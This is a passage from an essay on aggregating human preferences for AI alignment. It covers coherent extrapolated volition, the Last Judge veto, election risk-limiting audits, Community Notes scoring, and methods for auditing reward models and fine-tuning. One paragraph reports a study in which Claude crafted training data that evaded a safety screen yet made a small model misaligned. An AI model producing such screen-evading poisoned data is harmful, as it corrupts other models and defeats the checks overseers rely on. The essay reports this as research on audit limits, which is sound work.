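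Another commenter replies that this happens only when people fail to think things through. Someone who learns a new fact should reinterpret everything they learned before it, and then the order stops mattering. This is correct for beliefs about facts, because Bayes' theorem multiplies a person's odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. But acquiring a taste changes what a person values, and no theorem guarantees that such changes produce the same values in any order.

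Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty. Nobody can use the standards of their wiser self before becoming wiser, so the procedure has to start from what today's person would count as wisdom if they knew more, then let that improved person revise the standard. Each revision adds distance from the original person. If the first attempt gives no coherent answer, he would let programmers try a second order of evaluation. He accepted that there might be several stable endpoints, provided each was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the alternative is extinction. On a disputed question, though, whoever chooses the order may determine the answer, as a committee chair can by deciding which motions are voted on first when majority preferences form a cycle.

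*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an earlier forum post, makes the more radical complaint that more knowledge replaces a person's values instead of revealing them. A hunter who wants to become chief might, with a different upbringing, have cared only about mathematics, so the post concludes that there is nothing the hunter "really" wants. Similarly, someone who already knows a film no longer wants to watch it. A commenter answers that CEV is based on what the better-informed self thinks the present self should have, not on what it wants for itself, just as someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again.

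### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers call this kind of view an ideal advisor theory. Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013), the latter a pseudonymous co-author, ask in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* whether the standard objections to such theories also count against CEV. They take four from a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Sobel:

- A person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different ideal self for each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice.
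- Some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can spoil a person's judgment of another. The advisor would have to live each life in turn, with amnesia in between. Once all the memories returned, the advisor might see each life quite differently from the person who had lived it.
- The experience might drive the advisor insane.
- An advisor used to perfection might think the ordinary person better off dead, as someone might think of their own life after severe brain damage.

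Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply with a model in which many extrapolated versions of a person, from different times and along different paths, form a parliament where they vote and trade. This lets versions that disagree reach a decision, and none of them needs amnesia because none has to live every life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that members may misjudge lives they haven't lived, and that if most paths lead to madness, selecting members at random would produce "a vote by the mad".

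The reply moves the aggregation problem to within each person. The preferences of three versions of one annotator can form a Condorcet cycle as easily as those of three annotators, so the parliament needs a rule for resolving cycles. One commenter on the post asks why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to disagreements between people. Muehlhauser and crazy88 could fairly answer that CEV only has to estimate what is good for someone well enough for an AI to create a good future, not define it. A rough method can do that even if it would fail as a philosophical theory.

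They leave the fourth objection open. In his comments on the post, Yudkowsky traces it to people's habit of judging gains and losses relative to their current situation, with losses hurting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. An advisor with that habit would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. But any extrapolation would have to remove the habit anyway, because it produces circular preferences. An advisor who judged outcomes directly, and had an accurate model of how the ordinary person experiences life, would see improvements to that life as gains. Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, since heroin addicts have first-hand experience of heroin and think very highly of it.

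### Who is included

CEV extrapolates the volitions of all people alive now and nobody else. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. If people would come to care about animals on reflection, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might also be strange or even dreadful. Finally, animals won't support or oppose the project.

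He admits that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out everyone except the AI's builders, so he has to rely mainly on the third. "Everyone alive" is an obvious place for rivals to draw the line, and people left outside it would have a motive to fight. But infants and uncontacted tribes can't fight or withdraw support either. He includes them partly because ignoring powerless people seems unfair, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, which is also true of many animals.

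A commenter on the entry does not find the line obvious. One could weight people by their present influence, or include the dead or future generations. Counting everyone equally would also drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to fight over AI. A vote can't settle the matter, because somebody has to decide who votes.

Yudkowsky also considered giving each person a separate wish. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate wishes could not replace the rules for how those wishes interact.

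### Bargaining with fanatics

The Arbital entry uses an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to weigh strong preferences against weak ones. Delegates for each extrapolated person bargain in a parliament, where they can use most of their influence on the issues that matter most to that person. A small group that cared deeply about animals could then protect them, since few other people would gain much from harming animals.

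In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who want everyone else tortured, which would be worth −100 to each victim. The other 99% agree on an outcome worth 1 to each of them. If there is no deal, a member of the 99% can expect

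$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

For the majority, a deal that gives the fanatics everything except the torture, and is worth 0 to everyone else, is better than no deal. If the fanatics can imagine something worth −10,000 to the majority, having no deal is worth about −99, and the majority's delegates should accept almost all of the original torture to avoid it. The fanatics will agree if they prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a 1% chance of the worst one.

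Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but this doesn't help here because the fanatics sincerely hold the preferences they report. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note. He wrote that it was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

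Dropping the random draw creates another problem, Cederborg notes, because a united majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, however narrow its lead. He proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, since their victims wouldn't approve. However, the proposal's effect depends heavily on what counts as a preference about someone. For example, a wish to ban factory farming is partly a wish about farmers.

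The rule in the 2004 essay would have avoided the fanatics' trap. The AI does nothing without strong agreement, so a group gains little by threatening to disagree. But a determined minority can still block changes that would help nearly everyone, which hurts people who are already badly off.

### Checking the result without steering it

CEV could go wrong in many ways, so the builders would want to check what it recommends before letting the AI act. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they programmed in their own values, it would arrange glorious deaths in battle. If they used CEV and checked the output, they would find a future without such deaths and be strongly tempted to overrule it. If they refused on principle to look, a mistake in their design could destroy the world. Looking may also be dangerous, because a simulated future could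 contain material that manipulates whoever examines it.

Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2004 by imagining an American from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so their horror alone doesn't show that the procedure has failed.

His compromise limits what a reviewer can do. A single person, the Last Judge, looks at the outcome and answers only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else, so they can't adjust the design until it produces a future they like. The Arbital entry suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off when the answer is "stop". The 2004 essay puts the rule this way: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." OpenAI's staff had much more control over the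 changes its public survey suggested, because they could choose which ones to adopt.

If people can use an off switch often enough, they can steer the outcome by rejecting results until they get one they like. Choosing among three outcomes gives the chooser $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen gives 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. The Arbital entry adds a practical reason to stop there. After a dozen failures, the version that finally passes probably still has hidden flaws.

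The judge also has to recognize a disaster. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees grieving parents in the predicted future, along with sophisticated moral arguments for whatever happened to their children. This could be an error in the AI or moral progress that the judge is too backward to appreciate, and the judge has to give a single answer for the whole future.

In the entry he also worries about a future that works exactly as designed. Suppose 90% of people, even on reflection, would be happy to let others own and abuse artificial beings with feelings, as long as they were among the owners. He proposes a check in three stages, which doesn't require anyone to look at the output:

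1. Extrapolate everyone. Then extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and let them vote the first result up or down without amending it. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
2. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors vote on this fallback in the same way.
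3. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

Two further rules prevent strategic voting. The procedure removes any concern that extrapolated people have about the coming check, so that the check can't influence what they want. It also stops the contributors from considering what would happen after a rejection, so they have to judge whether a result is too horrible to allow rather than whether they would do better under the fallback.

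Yudkowsky defends the fallback as poetic justice, arguing that someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others leave them out. But the filter is still a moral judgment that the programmers build in, whereas in 2004 he refused to add even a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The votes also give the project's funders and engineers a veto that nobody else has, although they can't use it to propose anything.

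The three stages protect against other people's bad values better than against bad engineering. The contributors who vote are extrapolations produced by the same procedure as the result they vote on. If the procedure gets people's values wrong, it may get the contributors wrong in the same way, and they will approve a future that the real contributors would have rejected immediately. A living person has to look at the output to catch that kind of fault, despite the temptation that involves.

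## What an audit would have to establish

A person who inspects an AI's output, as the Last Judge would for CEV, can say whether it looks acceptable. An audit has to trace how the developer got from people's judgments to that output. The table breaks this process into six links, any of which can fail even if the other five hold.

| Link | What can go wrong | Evidence an outsider would need | Who holds it now |
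|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | The wrong people vote, or the developer drops some of them | Recruitment criteria, screening tests, and who took part or was removed | Developer and labeling contractors |
| Recording ballots | Votes go missing, or someone alters or invents them | The original votes, and something outside the database to check them against | Developer and labeling contractors |
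| Filtering and labeling | Discarding or merging votes changes the winner | The votes before and after each step, and the code for each step | Developer |
| Applying the rule | The training procedure amounts to a different rule from the announced one | The loss function, the weights, and how the developer paired responses | Developer |
| Fitting the reward model | Its scores contradict the rule's ranking | The reward model, or a way to query it | Developer |
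| Training the policy | Other training outweighs the reward, or the company deploys a different model | The starting model, the training settings, and proof of which model is running | Developer, and sometimes a separate deployer |

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list many of these choices as decisions for organizations, including how to resolve disagreements between annotators. They also note that a company that sells a device with a language model inside may control the user data for later fine-tuning, while the company that built the model controls the training method. An auditor with full access to one company would then see only part of the process.

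Filtering alone can decide the outcome: keeping only one majority label per pair turns B's win on the 51-to-49 ballots into a win for A. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, points out that the sampling of responses can also decide it. On the same ballots, standard reward learning prefers B only if C makes up more than 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, and prefers A if C is rarer. An auditor with all 100 ballots and the exact loss function, but no record of the sampling, couldn't say which response should have won.

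### How election audits limit risk

Elections have the best-developed audits of any voting procedure. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, a method already used in 16 states (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to choose which paper ballots to check by hand. If the sample doesn't give enough evidence for the reported winner, auditors examine more ballots and may end up counting all of them.

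The reported winner of the Texas Senate race led by 12 points. Suppose auditors check a two-candidate race with that margin, 56% to 44%, by drawing ballots at random and keeping a running number that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.56/0.5 = 1.12 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.44/0.5 = 0.88 for each ballot for the other candidate, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely, and because 1.12 and 0.88 average to 1, the number doesn't tend to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and it is lower still if the reported winner actually lost. If the reported result is right, the audit takes a little over 400 ballots on average, however many people voted.

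The 1-in-20 figure is the risk limit. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, defines it as the largest chance that the audit will not lead to a full hand count when such a count would show a different winner. A 5% risk limit therefore means that the audit would miss a wrong result at most 5% of the time, not that the reported winner has a 95% chance of having won.

Close races need far larger samples. With a 1-point margin, the same calculation gives about 60,000 ballots. Auditors can use a smaller sample if the counting machine records how it read each ballot, because they can then compare individual records with the paper. A misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, so reversing a 1-point margin takes errors on at least one ballot in 200. A random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. Real audits need more ballots, to allow for harmless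 misreadings. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1,200 ballots for Connecticut at that margin and a 5% risk limit. Auditors there would need to read over 500,000 if they had to check whole batches against their totals.

A risk-limiting audit assumes that the paper ballots are trustworthy. Officials should therefore first carry out what *Auditing Elections* calls a compliance audit. They check that the number of ballots sent out matches the number that came back used, spoiled or blank, that only eligible people voted, and that seals and custody logs show no tampering. Without this evidence, the risk-limiting audit is "security theater", because a full count of bad ballots would only confirm the wrong winner. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) says that an election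 that fails its compliance audit should have no declared outcome and should be run again.

Benaloh and colleagues also explain why paper matters. Paper ballots allow a voting system to be software-independent, meaning that an undetected error in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Voters can check the ballots, and no program can rewrite them. A click in an annotation tool leaves no such record, so an auditor would have nothing to check the developer's database against. Asking the annotators again wouldn't verify it, since some of them rate the same text differently on different days, so annotators would need receipts from the time of the vote.

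### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is closer to training, because a statistical model does the counting. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the core of the model, which predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$:

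$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The model infers a position on a spectrum of opinion for each rater, $f_u$, and each note, $f_n$. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of $f_u$ and $f_n$ is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's bridging score, which measures helpfulness that shared opinions don't explain. X displays a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further conditions.

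Suppose 70 raters are at +1 on the spectrum and 30 are at −1. One note pleases all 70 and none of the 30, while another pleases 60% of each group. The first note wins on simple approval, 70% to 60%. If we set $\mu$ and $i_u$ to zero and ignore the penalties used in fitting, the model gives the first note a bridging score of 0.5 and a position of 0.5, and the second note a score of 0.6 and a position of 0. X would display only the second. As with the group-aware consensus score in Collective Constitutional AI, a group can't win just by being larger.

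*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X replaced majority rule with this model on 28 February 2022, announced the change, and showed contributors a banner explaining it. Under X's documented filters, a note needs at least five ratings before it can get a label, and a rater's votes count only after ten ratings. A developer who switched from individual votes to majority labels would be making a comparable change, but would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

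Any registered user can download the notes, the ratings and each note's status history, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), and the code is also public. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on data that included 1.79 million notes and 149.6 million ratings. Their results matched X's status for 99.7% of notes. This is strong evidence that X runs the code it publishes, but the match rate makes it look slightly stronger than it is, because X displays only about a tenth of all notes and a program that displayed none would be right about 90% of the time. If every mismatch involved a displayed note, the error rate among displayed notes would be about 3%.

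Re-running the code can also reveal faults in the rule itself. Laprevotte shows that a favorable rating can lower a note's score. With the rest of the model held fixed, a note with $k$ ratings has the score

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the other terms predict. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note with 20 ratings and an average of 0.58 scores 0.4004 and passes. If another rater then likes it slightly more than predicted, by 0.3, its score falls to 0.397 and it no longer passes. The flaw belongs to the announced rule, so an audit that only checked whether X followed the rule would find nothing wrong.

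*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people who usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings. A note's status can change until it locks two weeks after the note's creation, so an auditor has to know which ratings had arrived at the time of a decision. That can be difficult because X keeps only the latest version of its public files. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the exact ratings file it used, from June 2026, is no longer available. X doesn't release its estimates for raters and notes either, so *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) had to reconstruct them week by week.

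Meta bases its notes program on X's published algorithm, but Laprevotte describes Meta's version as closed-source. Meta has reported that it publishes 6% of proposed notes. Without the program's code, outsiders can't repeat the kind of check that Chuai and colleagues made on X.

### What carries over to training

The first three links could work much as they do in these two systems. A developer could publish its recruitment criteria, the votes and the filters, and anyone could compute Borda counts or majority contests from the ballots. An auditor could choose which records to check by rolling dice in public. None of this depends on how complicated the final model is.

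Auditing becomes difficult at the reward model, because nobody can compute a large neural network's scores by hand from the ballots. Community Notes also needs a computer, but its model, with about 9 million parameters, is small enough for X to refit every hour. Small numerical differences between two runs rarely matter there, because each note gets one of only three statuses. In language model training, such differences can grow. Two honest runs can produce different networks if they process the data in a different order or round numbers differently, and a large $\beta$ then magnifies small differences between their rewards. An auditor would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest developer could hide changes within that tolerance.

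Risk-limiting audits also need a clear definition of a wrong outcome, which in an election is that someone else won. A policy has no single winner, but one could define failure as, for example, the reward model reversing the announced rule's order on more than 1% of the pairs that people voted on. Checking about 300 random pairs and finding no reversals would then be enough for a 5% risk limit. But the remaining reversals could all concern abortion or medical advice, and the audit would not cover responses that nobody compared. When an election audit finds a problem, a full hand count supplies the right answer, but here there is no correct model to recover, so the remedy would be to train again.

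### Obstacles to disclosure

Publishing ballots can expose the people who cast them. Benaloh and colleagues describe pattern voting, in which someone who buys a vote tells the voter to fill in the other contests in a particular pattern, so that the ballot can be recognized when it is published. A sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations. Comparing 20 pairs of responses allows over a million combinations, so removing annotators' names isn't enough. Benaloh and colleagues would publish the votes in each contest separately and have officials commit cryptographically, in advance, to a hidden list that links the records to the ballots. The same could be done for pairs of responses. However, outsiders would no longer see which votes came from the same annotator, which they would need to know to detect coordinated voting and estimate how strongly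 people feel.

Trade secrecy is another obstacle, because comparisons are expensive to collect and publishing the reward model would give competitors much of the comparisons' value. But without the reward model, an auditor who finds that the deployed model contradicts the ballots can't tell whether the error came from fitting the rewards or training the policy. If the developer used direct preference optimization, the auditor would need access to both the policy and the starting model to calculate the implied rewards.

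Repeating the training would test several links at once, but few outsiders could afford to do so for a frontier model. The cost may also be rising. Coyne notes that early RLHF took little computing power compared with pretraining, but post-training now takes a growing share.

Developers also train models in sequence, so preferences collected for earlier models can influence which responses people are later asked to compare, as they did for InstructGPT, or how a grader model interprets a principle. An auditor has to either take the earlier models as given or trace the training of each one, including any models it was built from.

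Finally, openness helps manipulators. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can game the bridging score by pretending to agree across political lines. These attacks are a better argument for controlling who votes than for hiding the rule. Elections publish their rules in advance and rely on voter registration and secret ballots to protect against manipulation, whereas an open platform has to work out which accounts belong to the same campaign.

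### Does the public need to see the count?

Some people would say that the effort is misplaced. They would argue that the ballots needn't be published if the model works well and passes its safety tests, just as passengers don't read an aircraft's inspection records before boarding. If the training does need checking, experts could do it in confidence, which would also protect privacy and trade secrets.

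In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a system can perform well without having authority. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is rightfully exercised. Research on courts and police suggests that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. Abiri argues that even a system's correct decisions look arbitrary if people can't see why it made them. His main evidence is social media, which made it far easier to speak and organize but still led to a crisis of trust over who sets the rules.

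He distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by trade secrets. Disclosure removes only the second kind. For the first, he would accept substitutes such as a public rulebook, a log of changes and impartial review of disputed decisions. A developer could provide all of these for its aggregator without publishing any network weights.

Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, which makes the case for audits weaker than it first appears. A staged audit that fooled everyone would create legitimacy in this sense, while an honest one might not. In Texas, officials rolled the dice in public, yet one critic called the audit "worse than useless" and another demanded a full hand count and every custody record. (The demand for custody records has some merit, since the audit depends on them.) To justify a real audit, one has to add that people's trust ought to depend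 on whether the developer followed its procedure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by grounding the legitimacy of law in transparent and publicly accountable processes, which it contrasts with the often opaque choice of principles and safety filters for AI models.

Good results are enough only if people agree on which results are good. Everyone wants the aircraft to land safely, but on the 51-to-49 ballots, either winner disappoints about half the people. The losing side can't tell from tests of the finished model whether it lost fairly. To judge that, it needs to know the rule and have some assurance that the developer applied it.

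Confidential expert review could provide that assurance if both sides trust the experts. It may be the only practical option for the reward model and the policy, but it is harder to defend for the ballots. Benaloh and colleagues consider an audit that ends in a hand count behind closed doors, and ask why the public should believe the count was accurate.

### The right audit depends on what annotators are for

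Coyne's distinction between annotators as extension, evidence and authority helps determine how much of this a developer owes anyone. Each role calls for different annotators and a different standard for the finished model.

| Role of annotators | Who should take part | Effect of removing those who disagree with the developer | What an auditor should compare the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Improves the data | The designers' stated policy |
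| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Helps only if the developer knows better | Independent findings |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | Distorts the estimate | A separate survey of the community |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Takes away people's votes | The ballots, counted by the announced rule |

When OpenAI recruited contractors for InstructGPT, it counted against candidates any rate of agreement with its researchers below 75%. This was ordinary quality control for people hired to extend the researchers' judgment, but if they had been meant to represent the public, it would have illegitimately excluded people for their views. Coyne contrasts this with a 2022 project at Anthropic that didn't filter workers by agreement and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.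 An auditor therefore has to establish the annotators' role before looking at any data, because the same filter can be acceptable for one role and unacceptable for another.

Most of the tools of election auditing are needed only for the last row. Coyne thinks developers have a fair claim to decide matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, because their product and reputation are at stake. Letting them decide also keeps it clear who is responsible for any harm. Recounting annotators' votes on tone would be pointless if developers were free to overrule them. To check the correct dose of a medicine, an auditor should consult the medical evidence, whatever the annotators said. Coyne recommends giving annotators authority over whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, so an auditor would need to check the ballots, the voting rule and the count.

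A developer could avoid the strictest audit by never claiming to have given the public a vote. Coyne worries more that a company may advertise that experts or representatives of the public decided how its model behaves, while keeping the power to select, instruct and overrule them. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because blame for the model's behavior appears to pass to people who didn't really control it. An auditor could look for it by asking how often staff overruled the annotators and whether anyone recorded those decisions.

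Coyne recommends separate pipelines for qualities that call for different roles. An auditor would then have several chains to check, and would also have to examine how someone decided how much each pipeline counts when a response is accurate but offensive, or polite but wrong. In Collective Constitutional AI, staff decided how much the harmlessness data counted.

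## Methods for auditing an aggregator

Researchers have developed tools that each check part of the process that turns ballots into a deployed model. An auditor can read the preference data, search the reward model for indefensible scores, demand a cryptographic proof about the training, or test the finished model's behavior. A developer can also build the system so that outsiders can inspect the vote directly.

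### Reading the preference data

Comparisons record what annotators chose but not why. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues try to recover the reasons in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) using a list of written principles. For each pair of responses, a language model judges which one fits each principle better, if either does. The principles agree on a pair if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They conflict if two principles favor different responses. On the remaining pairs, no principle favors either response.

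Legal scholars call a judge's freedom to decide what the law leaves open "discretion", and Buyl and colleagues measure the same freedom in annotators. Arbitrariness is the share of choices that go against the principles when the principles agree. When two principles conflict, the supremacy of principle $c$ over principle $c'$ is the share of choices that fit $c$. Each principle then gets a priority weight $w$, fitted so that

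$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'}) \approx \text{supremacy of } c \text{ over } c'.$$

For example, if caution and helpfulness conflict on 200 pairs and annotators choose the cautious response on 150 of them, the supremacy of caution over helpfulness is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between their weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to principles instead of responses, so the weights can't represent a cycle among principles. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators' weights put in opposite orders. Two unrelated orders would have a discrepancy of 50% on average.

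Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness half of the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used the 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI as principles, and GPT-4o judged which responses fitted them. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. The table also treats reward models and language models as annotators, and reports discrepancy relative to the human choices. Each cell gives the Anthropic figure first, then the PKU-SafeRLHF figure.

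| Annotator | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9%, 14.4% | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8%, 13.6% | 14.3%, 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9%, 13.1% | 20.5%, 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1%, 48.2% | 69.0%, 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3%, 50.3% | 71.2%, 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0%, 58.7% | 39.1%, 42.3% |
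| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1%, 60.1% | 43.9%, 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6%, 7.7% | 52.8%, 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3%, 6.9% | 36.6%, 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7%, 0.9% | 35.1%, 25.1% |

Buyl and colleagues compare today's alignment process to a "kangaroo court", partly because of the 28.9% figure. The comparison seems too harsh, because the annotators never saw these 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is only one reading. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons, so ordinary disagreement would produce a gap of roughly this size. GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little because it measures agreement with GPT-4o's own judgments.

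Comparing the reward models with the language models is more useful to an auditor. The reward models reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but RLHF with those reward models brought neither language model closer to people. Discrepancy rose slightly in all four cases, by less than the margin of error. An audit of the reward models alone would have missed this. However, the team tested the language models by asking them which of two responses was better, not by measuring what they write. On the Anthropic data, Llama-3 did worse than a coin toss, which may reflect how a small model handles such questions more than how it behaves in conversation. The three deployed models date from 2024, so their figures illustrate the method rather than describe current products.

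The measures also treat all the people behind a dataset as one annotator, so an auditor can't tell whether a supremacy of 0.75 reflects noise or disagreement unless the data record which choices came from the same person.

An auditor with no list of principles can try to extract one from the preference data. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model propose principles that would explain individual choices, merges similar proposals, and keeps the ones that best predict the choices. It then tests whether a model given only those principles can reproduce the original annotations. Success shows that the principles summarize the data well, but not that annotators had them in mind. If longer answers also tend to be more informative, "choose the longer response" and "choose the more informative response" will predict nearly the same choices,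 but training on one will produce a different model from training on the other.

Reading the data also can't show that they are safe to train on. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practice against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An outside auditor who reads a sample of comparisons is in a weaker position than that screen, because a developer or contractor with bad intentions could practice evading the audit in private.

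### Searching the reward model

A reward model gives an auditor something more definite to examine, because it returns a score for any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have 256,000.

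Two reward models from the same developer differed widely in which words they scored highly as "the greatest thing ever". The one built on Gemma 2 scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but the word "homosexuals" scored second-lowest, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of harmlessness training, since words for minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators reject. Probably no annotator ever voted on that word as the greatest thing ever. The score comes from generalization, so an auditor who checked only the annotators' votes would not find it.

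The ten rankings all correlated positively, but some only loosely. How close two models stood on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and whether they shared a base model together explained 80% of the variation in how similar they were. Leaderboard closeness accounted for most of this. The small contribution from the base model and a general tendency to score common words above rare ones both suggest that reward models inherit some of their leanings from pretraining. If so, two developers could train on the same ballots with the same loss and get different reward models. The study doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, since the ten models also differ in developer and size.

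Christian and colleagues also found that, for most of the reward models they tested, scores varied more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones when the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing ever. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only half of the models showed this clearly. The researchers infer that asking annotators which response is better, but never which is worse, may leave reward models insensitive to degrees of harm.

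The search covers every possible one-token answer to a single prompt. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are more than 16 billion two-token answers, so longer texts need a guided search, which can miss strange scores. A strange score may not matter if the language model would never write that text. An auditor who also has the ballots should query the reward model on the pairs that people voted on, to find any unanimous preference that the model reverses.

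These searches show what a reward model scores highly without explaining how it computes the score. An explanation would be better evidence, because it could cover texts that nobody thought to test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, because doing so has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so an auditor shouldn't base a verdict on them.

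### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can let others check statements about its ballots or its model without revealing either. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that hides the data but keeps the developer from substituting other data later. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about the committed data is true and reveals nothing else.

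The choice of what to prove matters more than the choice of cryptography. A developer could prove that it carried out every step of the announced training on the committed ballots, or only that the finished model gets a certain score on texts that an auditor chooses. Proving the score takes far less computation, but many different sets of ballots could have led to the same score.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove the training steps. Their system applies to LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting model and the training program, including the loss function and learning rates. For each step, it then proves three things:

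- The batch of examples came from the committed dataset.
- The loss and its gradient follow the program, within a stated rounding error.
- The new weights follow from the old ones by the announced update.

Each proof contains a fingerprint of the model before and after the step, so nobody can skip a step or insert an extra one. The software combines all the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds.

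With texts of 2,048 tokens, proving one training step took 16.8 seconds for the smaller of two LoRA sizes and 31.2 seconds for the larger. One pass through the team's 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving the whole pass on one machine would take about 15 hours for the smaller size and 27 hours for the larger.

Akgül and colleagues trained on example answers, not comparisons, but they describe how to extend their method to direct preference optimization. A developer could then prove that it minimized the announced loss on the committed ballots, which is almost exactly what an auditor of an aggregator wants to know. The system can also enforce quotas. In one demonstration, they used it to prove that medical examples made up no more than 5% of each pass through the data. A developer could show the same way that annotators from each region had supplied an agreed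 share of the comparisons.

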